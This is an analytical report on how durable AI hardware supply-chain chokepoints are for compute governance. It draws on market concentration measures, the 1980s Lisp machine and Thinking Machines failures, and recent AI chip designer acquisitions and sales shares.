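# The Durability of Compute Chokepoints as AI Hardware Changes

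## What makes computing hardware a point of control

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or information about it, to govern artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the machines that supply it. Most of that power comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first designed for video games) and Google's TPUs.

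Only a few companies can make these chips, and those companies depend on a few others for machines and parts. A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they, or their governments, can deny others the product. The United States has used chip chokepoints against China. In August 2022, for example, it announced licensing requirements that covered exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Researchers have since proposed much wider uses, up to international treaties on AI. How well these uses work depends on a chokepoint's durability, meaning how long it continues to allow effective denial or monitoring.

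### From design to data centre

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factory. It designs chips, pays other firms to make them, and sells them. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), designing a chip takes thousands of engineers years of work and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The engineers need specialised design software, which comes mainly from a few firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, so those firms can withhold the tools a designer needs. A designer can also refuse to sell to its customers, and its government can force it to do so. Nvidia says in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market because it has no competitive product that both the American and Chinese governments would approve.

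The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates this step; its leadership said in 2024 that its technology went into 99% of the world's AI accelerators. TSMC can turn a designer away, but more often it rations capacity. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that the foundry's most advanced capacity was still short in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and Apple continued to take most of it, while Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had won a larger allotment. Nvidia lists as a business risk that suppliers may withdraw commitments or serve a competitor first.

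TSMC itself depends on a supplier it cannot replace, the Dutch company ASML. Leading-edge chips need EUV lithography, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells the machines. Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography firms, have no working EUV product. ASML, or the Dutch government through export licences, can therefore deny the machines to a foundry or a whole country.

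A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, and three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Joining processor and memory is a separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, and a designer that has both parts can still be unable to get them packaged. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield.

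Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the packaged chips into servers for data centres. Few AI developers own enough servers, so most rent them from cloud providers. The three largest providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold over 60% of the global cloud market. A cloud provider can refuse a customer by closing its account, which makes it the only supplier in the chain that can cut off access to chips already sold.

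### Four properties of compute

The usual case for governing AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper can copy it almost for free, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of chips that, by contrast, make them governable.

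*Detectability* comes from size. One example is an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so its 2,500 servers draw about 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A building that uses a town's worth of power needs permits and a grid connection, and it usually shows up on satellite images. But an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

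*Excludability* means whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also has finite throughput, so computing time used by one person is unavailable to others.

Computing hardware is also *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips, and each model has measurable specifications: operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of its links to other chips. Regulators can set thresholds in these units, which they cannot do for the talent of a research team.

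The last property is the *concentrated supply chain* described above. Sastry and colleagues add that supply is inelastic because entry barriers are high and output is slow to grow. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues also warn that these facts about the supply chain "could change over time", and that governability could change with them.

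That warning deserves more weight than one sentence gives it. Detectability, excludability and quantifiability follow largely from the fact that chips are physical objects which developers need in great numbers, whereas concentration describes the industry at a particular time. But Sastry and colleagues also hold that concentration strengthens the other three. An inspector can count chips at the factory gate when one foundry dominates. If there were twenty foundries, the chips would be just as countable, but someone would have to find them first.

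*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats concentration as a temporary opportunity, during which governments would have to develop and deploy the slower technical measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and argues that governments should preserve concentration as a governance asset by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers:

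HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first seller's share in percent, s₂ the second's, and so on. If one seller has 90% of a market and another has 10%, the index is 90² + 10² = 8,200. A single seller gives 100² = 10,000, the maximum, and ten equal sellers give 1,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page defines a highly concentrated market as one with an index above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same index, which is about 1.2 for the two-seller market.

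Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this scale to the whole AI supply chain. His values range from about 1,150 for the use of the most advanced AI models to 10,000 for EUV machines, with cloud services at 1,410. They are lower bounds because he squares only the shares of named firms. For advanced packaging, he counts only TSMC's 90% share, which gives 8,100.

### Market share and the power to deny

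Market share measures past sales, but a seller's power to deny supply depends on what a refused buyer can do next. Suppose two markets are each split 90–10, which gives both a concentration index of 8,200. In the first, the small seller has idle machines and its part fits the same socket, so a refusal by the large seller delays the buyer by a few weeks. In the second, the small seller has no spare output, its part requires a new design, and a new factory takes four years. Only the second market has a chokepoint. The IMF (2026), in its magazine *Finance & Development*, likewise counts a dominant share of an input as a choke point only if buyers also have difficulty finding alternatives.

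Switching costs are one source of that difficulty. Nvidia warns investors that qualifying a new foundry takes time and money, and design software has to match a particular foundry's manufacturing process. The company's customers have also written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming environment, so an equally fast rival chip would not fully replace one of Nvidia's.

Inventories weaken this control because a buyer with enough stock can wait out a refusal to sell. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls closed off that market. Any stacks that those customers stored would have delayed the effect of the controls. The installed base, meaning all the chips already sold and still working, provides similar protection, but that protection fades. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence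 as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that AI accelerators lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them.

The time needed to build new capacity probably matters most, and it varies widely between production steps. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. Advanced foundries take years to build, and no other company has yet matched ASML.

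The tightest supply constraint is not always in the most concentrated market, as packaging and memory show. TSMC's packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, but it eased within the year as the company added capacity. Memory then became the tighter constraint, although its concentration index (HHI) is only about half that of packaging. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, so a buyer turned away by one cannot go to the other two, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Still, a shortage is not quite a chokepoint, because it ends when new production lines open and hurts friendly buyers until then. For the three firms, which are based in two countries, to deliberately deny supply to a buyer, one or more governments would have to enforce the denial.

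Price is also a poor guide to control. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds 0.1% to the cost of the chip. The danger to the chipmaker is getting no gallium at all. HBM is an exception because it accounts for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips. Doubling its price would raise that cost by roughly two-thirds, so an HBM supplier can do real harm just by raising its price.

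Clayton and Maggiori, economists writing with Jesse Schreger, estimate that coercive power rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of the entire supply. The first alternative source therefore weakens a chokepoint most. A market whose Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index falls from 10,000 to 8,200 still looks almost monopolised, but the controlling country may have lost much of its power to deny supply. The effect also depends on where the alternative is. Li (2026), in *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel*, reported that Google and Nvidia were exploring Intel as a backup manufacturer and packager. That would weaken TSMC's hold on them but not Washington's, because Intel is an American company.

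### Plans that rely on concentration

Four kinds of plan depend on these chokepoints. Export controls bar firms from selling chips or chipmaking machines to certain countries or buyers without a licence. Chip tracking would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this feasible because so few foundries, packaging plants and memory makers exist. On-chip checks would be built into chips to report or restrict their use, so they need the cooperation of the companies that design and make most chips. Treaties with compute limits would commit states to keep AI training below an agreed amount of computing power. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

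Some of the plans need supply to be concentrated in fewer companies than others do. Export controls are meant to deny access to hardware, so a single willing supplier outside the controls can undo them. Tracking and treaty verification rely on monitoring, which works about as well with five suppliers as with one, provided that all five allow their records to be inspected.

### Four ways a chokepoint weakens

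A chokepoint can weaken through vendor exit, design change, commodity substitution or state-built replacement.

Vendor exit happens when a firm goes bankrupt, sells itself or leaves the market. The chokepoint tightens when a competitor leaves. For example, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 for gallium production as the last producers outside China stopped. If a plan relies on the firm that leaves, the plan loses a partner that kept sales records, answered to a known government and, for on-chip checks, may have held the cryptographic keys.

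When chip designs change, the existing suppliers may all survive, but new chips may no longer need what they make. The draft agreement would identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, though it acknowledges that these features only describe current designs. A chip that reached the same performance with another kind of memory would fall outside the definition, and HBM makers would lose their leverage over it. Some changes only move the control point. When Google or Amazon designs its own chips, it buys fewer from Nvidia but still relies on TSMC to make them.

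Commodity substitution, meaning the use of mass-market processors and machines that many sellers offer openly, would weaken control more. If developers could link enough gaming cards or older processors to do the work of data-centre chips, no single supplier could do much to stop them by refusing to sell. Substitution could also weaken monitoring, since Sastry and colleagues note that training spread over many sites, or over lower-quality chips, might be harder to detect.

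The controls themselves partly drive the remaining route, state-built replacement, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them. Nvidia tells its investors that its exclusion from China has helped competitors build up their own developers and customers. The company has an interest in saying so, but an estimate cited by the OECD supports the claim. It gives Huawei 28% of China's AI accelerator market by 2025, against Nvidia's 54%. Analysts disagree about how far China has come. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one who places the country generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography, and another who describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a country can design a good chip long before it can make the machines needed to mass-produce it.

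## How the AI computer makers of the 1980s rose and failed

Companies sold specialised AI computers long before Nvidia designed its first chip. From 1981, a few American firms offered Lisp machines, which were workstations built to run programs in Lisp, the language most American AI researchers then used. Sales reached about $200 million in 1986. By early 1993, the market leader had filed for bankruptcy and its three main rivals had left the business.

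### Why Lisp needed its own hardware

Lisp programs store almost everything, including their own code, as lists. A list is a chain of nodes, each holding the memory addresses of an item and of the next node. Lists grow and shrink while a program runs, so the computer must keep finding and reclaiming memory that the program no longer needs, a process called garbage collection.

Most serious Lisp work in the 1970s ran on the PDP-10, a large shared computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its memory was divided into 36-bit words, so a Lisp list node, which holds two addresses, fitted into one word with 18 bits for each address. But 18 bits can distinguish only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 words, or about 1.2 megabytes. *LISP Machine Progress Report* (1977) reported that some large Lisp programs already had trouble fitting. Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues expected future programs to need five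 or ten times as much space as the PDP-10 could address. Sharing the computer made this worse, because users' programs competed for main memory and the machine spent much of its time moving data to and from disk.

The compiled code was also bulky. In *Implementation of a list processing machine*, Knight (1979) compiled the same short factorial function for the PDP-10 and for the CADR, a Lisp machine he had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, report that the function took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, and 10 instructions and 160 bits on the CADR. The PDP-10 code was therefore 3.6 times as large, because its instructions were longer (36 bits instead of 16, a factor of 2.25) and it needed more of them (a factor of 1.6).

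Finally, the PDP-10 had no instruction to help with garbage collection, so software had to do all of that work.

The MIT group gave each user a whole processor and widened addresses to 24 bits, enough to reach 64 times as many words. Every word also carried a five-bit tag that recorded whether it held a number, an address or something else. The tags let the machine catch type errors as a program ran and let the garbage collector tell which words were addresses. Another two bits in each word let the machine store many lists as consecutive items, without an address for each next item, which halved their size.

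Bawden and colleagues described the MIT prototype's processor as "very unspecialized". Most of its support for Lisp was in microcode, rewritable low-level code that defines a processor's instructions. So much of the advantage came from clever encoding, which compiler writers might one day match on ordinary processors.

### Four makers and a small market

Bawden and colleagues estimated that a complete Lisp machine would cost about $80,000 if a company produced it. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that other laboratories were asking MIT for machines by 1980. Two companies grew out of the MIT lab that year. Richard Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) hoped to fund its growth from its own profits, and by the end of 1983 it had sold only 23 machines, each built by hand. Symbolics, under the lab's former administrator Russell Noftsker, took venture capital early and grew much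 faster.

Two large companies followed. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, licensed its design and released its own machine, the Explorer, in 1984. It could afford to lose money on these computers, and it put pressure on both smaller firms' prices. Xerox sold cheaper models, starting at $9,995 in 1985.

Phillips puts the 1986 shares of the Lisp machine market at 58% for Symbolics, 13% for LMI, 12% for Texas Instruments and 9% for Xerox. The Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index for these shares is about 3,760, well into the highly concentrated range. All four firms were American, so the market looked like a chokepoint, but the index excluded general-purpose workstations, which were about to become the serious competition.

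Symbolics' revenue, as Graylin and colleagues report it, peaked that year:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6m | $12.6m | $114.2m |
| 1987 | $82.1m | $21.6m | $103.7m |
| 1988 | $55.6m | $25.5m | $81.1m |

Product revenue fell by 45% in two years while service revenue doubled. Customers still paid for training and consulting but bought far fewer machines. Symbolics lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987, according to an IEEE article that Horton (1988) reposted online.

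LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Xerox moved its Lisp business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and closed it the next year. Texas Instruments dropped the Explorer in 1991. Symbolics lasted until January 1993, when it too filed for bankruptcy.

### Prices and speeds against Sun workstations

In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun workstation that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000. The Sun also ran a wide range of other software. Phillips reports a smaller price gap, about a factor of two, so the ratio depended on the models compared.

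*Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential GigaMos Systems document from December 1987, compares speeds on a standard set of Lisp tests. GigaMos had bought what was left of LMI and was developing its own Lisp processor, so it had little reason to flatter Sun. The table gives some of the document's times in seconds, using the faster of two Symbolics 3600 configurations.

| Test | Symbolics 3600 | Texas Instruments Explorer II | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 |
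|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak (function calls) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Boyer (theorem proving) | 9.40 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| Browse (pattern matching) | 21.43 | 12.60 | 22.10 | 5.09 |
| Traverse (linked structures) | 35.34 | 35.02 | 25.24 | 6.51 |
| FFT (floating-point arithmetic) | 3.87 | – | 69.46 | – |

On the first four tests, the Sun 4/260 was between 2.8 and 5.4 times as fast as the Symbolics machine. The older Sun 3/260 was also faster than the Symbolics machine on three of them, but it took 18 times as long on the floating-point test.

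These numbers are biased in Sun's favour. The Sun programs declared the type of every value in advance, which let the compiler leave out checks that Lisp machines made in hardware. GigaMos expected the Suns to take several times as long as the Explorer II if both ran under the same conditions. The two Suns in the table were also larger and more expensive than the $14,000 model.

Sims (1988), a programmer at the Space Telescope Science Institute, objected that such tests involved little garbage collection or disk traffic, both of which slow down real programs. In his results from software that scheduled the Hubble telescope, the Symbolics machine scored 3, the Explorer II 3.5 and an Apple Macintosh II running Lisp 0.75, with the original Explorer rated at 1. For a separate set of expert-system tools, he passed on a rumour that the Sun 3/260 and the Symbolics machine both rated 3. According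 to the IEEE article, too, the best Lisp machines were faster than workstations.

Symbolics may have kept a small lead on real work until 1988, especially where programmers did not want to declare types, but its machine cost at least twice as much.

### Three explanations

Symbolics' co-founder Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, attributes much of the company's failure to mass-market processors. Sun and its rivals could use the ever faster and cheaper chips that Intel, Motorola and IBM were developing, while Symbolics had to pay to develop its own. Suppose each new generation of processor costs $20 million to design. Spread over two million chips, that adds $10 to each. Only about 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes existed by 1988, so even if they had all shared a single design, it would have added nearly $2,900 to each machine.

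The same economics apply to software. The National Academies noted that programs for small, numerous computers were much more profitable to write than programs for large ones, so buyers of rare machines had fewer programs to choose from. Weinreb recalls that Symbolics badly needed other companies to write applications for its hardware. Only one company sold a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines, a design program called ICAD.

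The gap in speed kept widening after Symbolics' sales collapsed. *Description of Benchmarks* rates the Symbolics 3600 at about 65 times slower on the Tak test than the Sun Ultra 1, a mid-1990s workstation. But custom Lisp chips could still compete in 1988. The IEEE article reported that Texas Instruments' microExplorer, a Macintosh II with a Lisp chip on an added board, beat workstations of similar price. It cost $15,000 to $25,000 and did not save the product line.

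Evidence also supports the loss of military research money as an explanation. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that AI research had depended largely on public funds, and that most of the federal money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA also bought the machines through a purchasing centre, which began in March 1984 with 30 Symbolics 3600s for $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each, according to the Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*.

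It is less clear how much of the decline this explains. Graylin and colleagues link part of the decline to the end of "Star Wars", the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program that paid for many projects that used Symbolics computers. Their timing looks wrong, because federal records show the Initiative still paying for computers in May 1988. Weinreb also doubts that Star Wars researchers bought many Symbolics machines, but he agrees that losing DARPA money hurt.

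According to the timeline in KubeDojo's online history *The Second AI Winter*, DARPA's spending on expert systems rose until 1988 and did not fall until 1989–90. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, were the main reason companies bought Lisp machines. The timeline puts the first cuts to DARPA's wider AI and robotics budgets in 1987. If those dates are right, Symbolics' product sales were falling before the deepest cuts. None of these accounts gives the share of Symbolics machines bought with public money, which one would need to know to settle the matter.

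Symbolics's management mistakes are easy to document. Its 3600 computer was about a year late, and the successor was about two years late. The company built its own monitors because its engineers disliked the ones on sale, and in 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research. It signed ten-year office leases in 1986, just before sales fell. A manager also began selling the next model before it was ready, and customers stopped ordering the existing one.

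The most expensive mistake was probably Symbolics' refusal to sell its software separately. Graylin and colleagues say that between 1986 and 1988 many customers wanted only the software but had to buy the hardware to get it. The company did not switch fully to software until 1993. A project with Intel to run Lisp programs on ordinary processors might have helped, but the board cancelled it to save money.

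Still, mismanagement at Symbolics cannot explain why Texas Instruments and Xerox also left the market. Both had other businesses, more money and different managers. Tom Knight, another co-founder, told Phillips that Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better leadership. The funding cuts could have hurt all four makers, but they do not explain why some customers who still wanted Lisp bought other hardware. In early 1988 DEC and Hewlett-Packard were bringing out AI software for their own workstations. Competition from mass-market hardware therefore seems the best explanation for the end of the Lisp machine. Shrinking research budgets and disappointment with expert systems worsened the decline, and poor management deprived Symbolics of its best chance of surviving as a software company.

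### What happened to the users

Customers kept some support for a time after a vendor failed. On 28 April 1987, four weeks after filing for bankruptcy, LMI issued its *Release 3.0 Software Upgrade Price List* (1987), which offered existing owners new software if they committed to pay by the end of May. GigaMos, the American subsidiary of a Canadian company, bought LMI's remaining assets in June. GigaMos then failed because of an unrelated lawsuit, leaving LMI's customers with no successor to turn to.

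Symbolics' customers did better. Another company bought Symbolics' assets and kept supporting and upgrading its operating system, Genera. By 1999 the whole Genera environment could run on an ordinary DEC Alpha computer through an emulator, a program that imitates another machine's processor. It ran about as fast as it ever had on Symbolics' own chips, so customers no longer needed the original hardware.

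Owners of Lisp machines could also move their programs to ordinary computers. Common Lisp, a standard version of the language, made this much easier. According to KubeDojo's *The Lisp Machine Bubble*, a meeting DARPA held in 1981 prompted the work on it. If so, DARPA, which bought many Lisp machines, also helped their owners switch to other hardware. Symbolics itself developed a version of Lisp for personal computers and worked with other firms so that customers could write a program on its hardware and run it elsewhere.

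Laboratories switched machines gradually. Shortliffe describes a Stanford AI laboratory that still had 34 Explorers and two Symbolics machines in service after a Sun had become its central computer. Some software teams left before their vendor failed. A group at LMI that wrote a program for controlling industrial processes left in 1986 and founded Gensym, which was still in business in 1999.

Programs that relied on one vendor's own features were harder to move to other computers. Symbolics had written its own file system, email, graphics and window system in its own dialect of Lisp. David Moon, one of its lead engineers, later called its way of presenting information on screen "somewhat of a lost art". Weinreb later worked on an airline reservation system in Common Lisp. He called the tools there adequate but said he wished he had a Lisp machine again. Users could still do their work, and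 most of what they lost seems to have been this kind of convenience.

### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines, founded near Boston in 1983, depended on the government more visibly. Its Connection Machine used up to about 64,000 very simple processors, which all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. Danny Hillis had conceived the design at MIT as a tool for AI research, and DARPA gave the company a $4.5 million contract to build the machine (Taubes 1995, *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*).

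Thinking Machines' first model, the CM-1, cost about $5 million, which few AI laboratories could afford. Other scientists had little use for it because it could not run FORTRAN, their usual programming language, or do floating-point arithmetic. The company sold seven, most of them with DARPA subsidies. The CM-2 corrected both faults, but many early customers did most of their computing on its added floating-point processors and ignored the thousands of simple ones. With the CM-5, announced in 1991, the company gave up its custom processors for standard chips, as several rivals had already done.

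By then DARPA's role had become a scandal. In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the agency had subsidised the sale of about 24 Connection Machines. Taubes puts the total at $55 million, or 20% of the company's revenue until then. That percentage looks too low, because it implies lifetime revenue of $275 million, and sales were only $45 million in 1989, the first profitable year, and about $65 million in 1990.

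*High Performance Computing* (1993), a report on the same programme by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also counts 24 machines that DARPA (then called ARPA) had placed at research sites, although its list runs to January 1993. Three of them were CM-5s delivered in the last few months, which leaves 21 from earlier years. Tech Monitor reported that the company had sold about 40 machines in total when DARPA awarded it a later $12 million contract, some time before the CM-5 appeared. DARPA had therefore arranged at most about half of the sales up to then.

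DARPA did not always pay for the sales it arranged. GAO lists purchases worth at least $30 million, of which DARPA paid at least $14 million. The Navy, NASA and the Strategic Defense Initiative paid most of the rest. The $55 million in the press report may include money from these other agencies. DARPA's share of the company's revenue is therefore uncertain, but the company depended heavily on the agency, which paid for the first machine's development, found many of the buyers and often covered part of the price.

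Taubes writes that the Bush administration ended the subsidies after the scandal, but GAO's list suggests government buying continued on different terms. DARPA paid only $1.1 million of the roughly $10.6 million cost of the three late CM-5s. Few other customers wanted the machine. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. It later re-emerged as a small company selling software for its former competitors' computers.

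### If a government had relied on these vendors

The following scenario is hypothetical and inferred from these histories. If the United States had tried in 1985 to control advanced AI work by licensing every sale of a Lisp machine, the policy would have been easy to run at first. Four American firms made nearly all the machines, few existed, and each cost as much as a house or a car. A refused buyer would have had to go back to something like the PDP-10.

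The denial would probably have lasted two or three years. By 1988 the same buyer could have run Common Lisp on a Sun and lost some speed and convenience. Washington could have extended the licences to workstations, but then it would have had to screen a much larger market in which most customers had nothing to do with AI. Unlike Lisp machines, today's AI chips sell in such numbers that their designers can spread development costs widely. The economics that ruined Symbolics would apply to them only if another kind of hardware could do the same work and outsold them.

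A register of machines would have lasted longer than the denial, because owners kept their computers and many went on paying for service. But the sales records belonged to the vendors, so a government would have needed its own copy from the beginning. LMI's records would have passed to a foreign-owned company within three months of the bankruptcy filing and might have disappeared when that company collapsed.

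Checks built into the machines would have been more fragile. If LMI's Lisp machines had needed regular approval from the company to keep running, its failure would have either locked out lawful owners or forced someone to switch the check off. Emulators would have been another problem, because whoever controls one can change the code that imitates the check.

DARPA could also have exerted influence by attaching conditions to the grants and purchases that paid for many of the machines. Those conditions could have remained in force when researchers switched from Symbolics computers to Sun workstations, but they would have bound only the people DARPA funded, and only while the funding lasted.

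## Turnover among AI chip designers and the suppliers they share

Symbolics developed its own processors, software and even monitors. An AI chip designer today does much less in-house, because a foundry makes its chips and other firms supply the memory. When a designer fails or is sold, customers lose its future products and its engineers take their knowledge elsewhere, but the foundry, packaging lines and memory makers keep supplying its competitors. A rule that depends on a designer's cooperation may therefore stop working when that designer leaves the market, while one that works through TSMC or ASML stays in effect.

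### Five designers since 2016

Intel bought Nervana Systems, a Californian start-up with about fifty employees, in August 2016 for a reported $350 million to $408 million. It put Nervana's chief executive, Naveen Rao, in charge of its AI products. In November 2019 Intel presented two Nervana chips, the NNP-T for training models and the NNP-I for running them. A month later it bought a competitor, the Israeli company Habana Labs, for about $2 billion. Early in 2020 Intel stopped developing the NNP-T, but it promised to meet its existing commitments to NNP-I customers. Rao left and co-founded a company that sold software for training models.

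The Bristol chip designer Graphcore was valued at about $2.8 billion at the end of 2020, but its 2022 revenue was only $2.7 million. In 2023 it pulled out of China and blamed American export rules. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that also controls the chip designer Arm, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than Graphcore had raised from investors. SoftBank kept it as a subsidiary under the old name, so the designs, remaining staff, unsold chips and customer contracts stayed in one company. Britain still has jurisdiction over the Bristol headquarters, but a foreign parent now decides whether the product line continues.

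Nvidia's deal with Groq, a Californian designer of chips for running trained models, split the company up. On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other employees moved to Nvidia. Groq stayed independent under its former finance chief and kept running its cloud service. CNBC reported a price of $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation that September, and quoted an investor who said Nvidia was getting all of Groq's assets except the cloud business. Groq's announcement mentioned only the licence and the staff moves, so it is unclear who got any unsold chips.

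Two other American start-ups entered 2026 as independent companies, Cerebras and SambaNova. Cerebras sells processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. In the first half of 2024 it got 87% of its revenue from one customer, G42 of Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 it agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power until 2028, in a deal worth over $10 billion, and the next month investors valued it at $23 billion. SambaNova cut 15% of its staff in April 2025, and Intel then negotiated to buy it for a reported $1.6 billion, about a third of its 2021 valuation. The talks failed. In February 2026 SambaNova raised $350 million from investors including Intel, and it kept its designs, staff and support duties.

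| Company | Deal | Designs | Staff | Stock and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | Bought by Intel, 2016 | Intel, which dropped the training chip in 2020 | Joined Intel; chief executive left in 2020 | Intel |
| Graphcore | Bought by SoftBank, 2024 | Graphcore, as a subsidiary | Graphcore | Graphcore |
| Groq | Licence to Nvidia, 2025 | Groq, with a licence for Nvidia | Founder, president and others joined Nvidia | Groq runs the cloud service; ownership of stock unclear |

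TSMC made chips for four of these five companies. It made Nervana's NNP-T even though Intel had its own factories. TSMC also made the Habana chip that replaced the NNP-T, and both chips used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Intel kept the same suppliers when it switched chips.

Groq was the exception, showing that a designer could sell AI chips without any of the most concentrated suppliers. GlobalFoundries, based in New York State, made Groq's first chip with an older process that needs no EUV machine. The chip kept its data in memory on the processor itself, so it also needed no HBM and none of TSMC's packaging. But each chip held only 230 megabytes, so running a large model took hundreds of them. Groq's deal with Nvidia probably matters more for the durability of the chokepoint than the other two deals, because the engineers who knew how to avoid those suppliers now work for Nvidia, TSMC's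 biggest customer.

### What happens after a designer leaves

More exits are likely. In *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, Peddie, a graphics-chip industry analyst, counted 108 AI processor companies and expected only 25 to survive until 2030, which would mean losing about a quarter of the remaining companies every year for five years. New companies keep entering the market, however. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Nvidia's 'moat' under siege", cites a later count by Peddie's firm of about 150 companies working on more than 200 designs. Nvidia's prices help explain the interest. Huxiu puts a high-end Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75%, some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's.

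A failed designer's chips soon make up a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that this capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Suppose a designer accounts for 10% of it and stops selling. If growth continues at the same rate, its chips will account for 3% after one year and less than 1% after two, even if all of them still work. A regulator could therefore lose track of these chips without losing track of much AI computing capacity, though the missing chips could still be enough for one dangerous project.

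A large designer's exit would also free manufacturing capacity. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging at about 60%. If Nvidia sold fewer chips, TSMC could offer the unused packaging lines to AMD or Google, and total output might recover within a few quarters. These competitors would still need enough memory and production-ready chip designs.

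### Each designer's share of computing power

Epoch AI estimates sales chip by chip and converts them into "H100 equivalents" by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that companies had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by the end of 2025.

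The first two columns of the table below add up Epoch AI's estimates. The last column comes from Voronoi's graphic *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit. All figures are percentages of the five designers' total.

| Designer | All sales to September 2025 | July–September 2025 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64 | 61 | 66 |
| Google (TPU) | 17 | 20 | 22 |
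| Amazon (Trainium, Inferentia) | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| AMD | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Huawei | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a 90% confidence interval whose upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. For Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's January 2026 data show 388,000 H100 equivalents, while Voronoi shows 221,000. The higher number would give Amazon 8% of that quarter's total instead of 5%. The data omit the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, though Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

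Nvidia's share of newly sold computing power stayed between 61% and 65% in every quarter from the start of 2024 to September 2025. Google's share rose from 13% to 20%, mostly at the expense of Amazon and Huawei.

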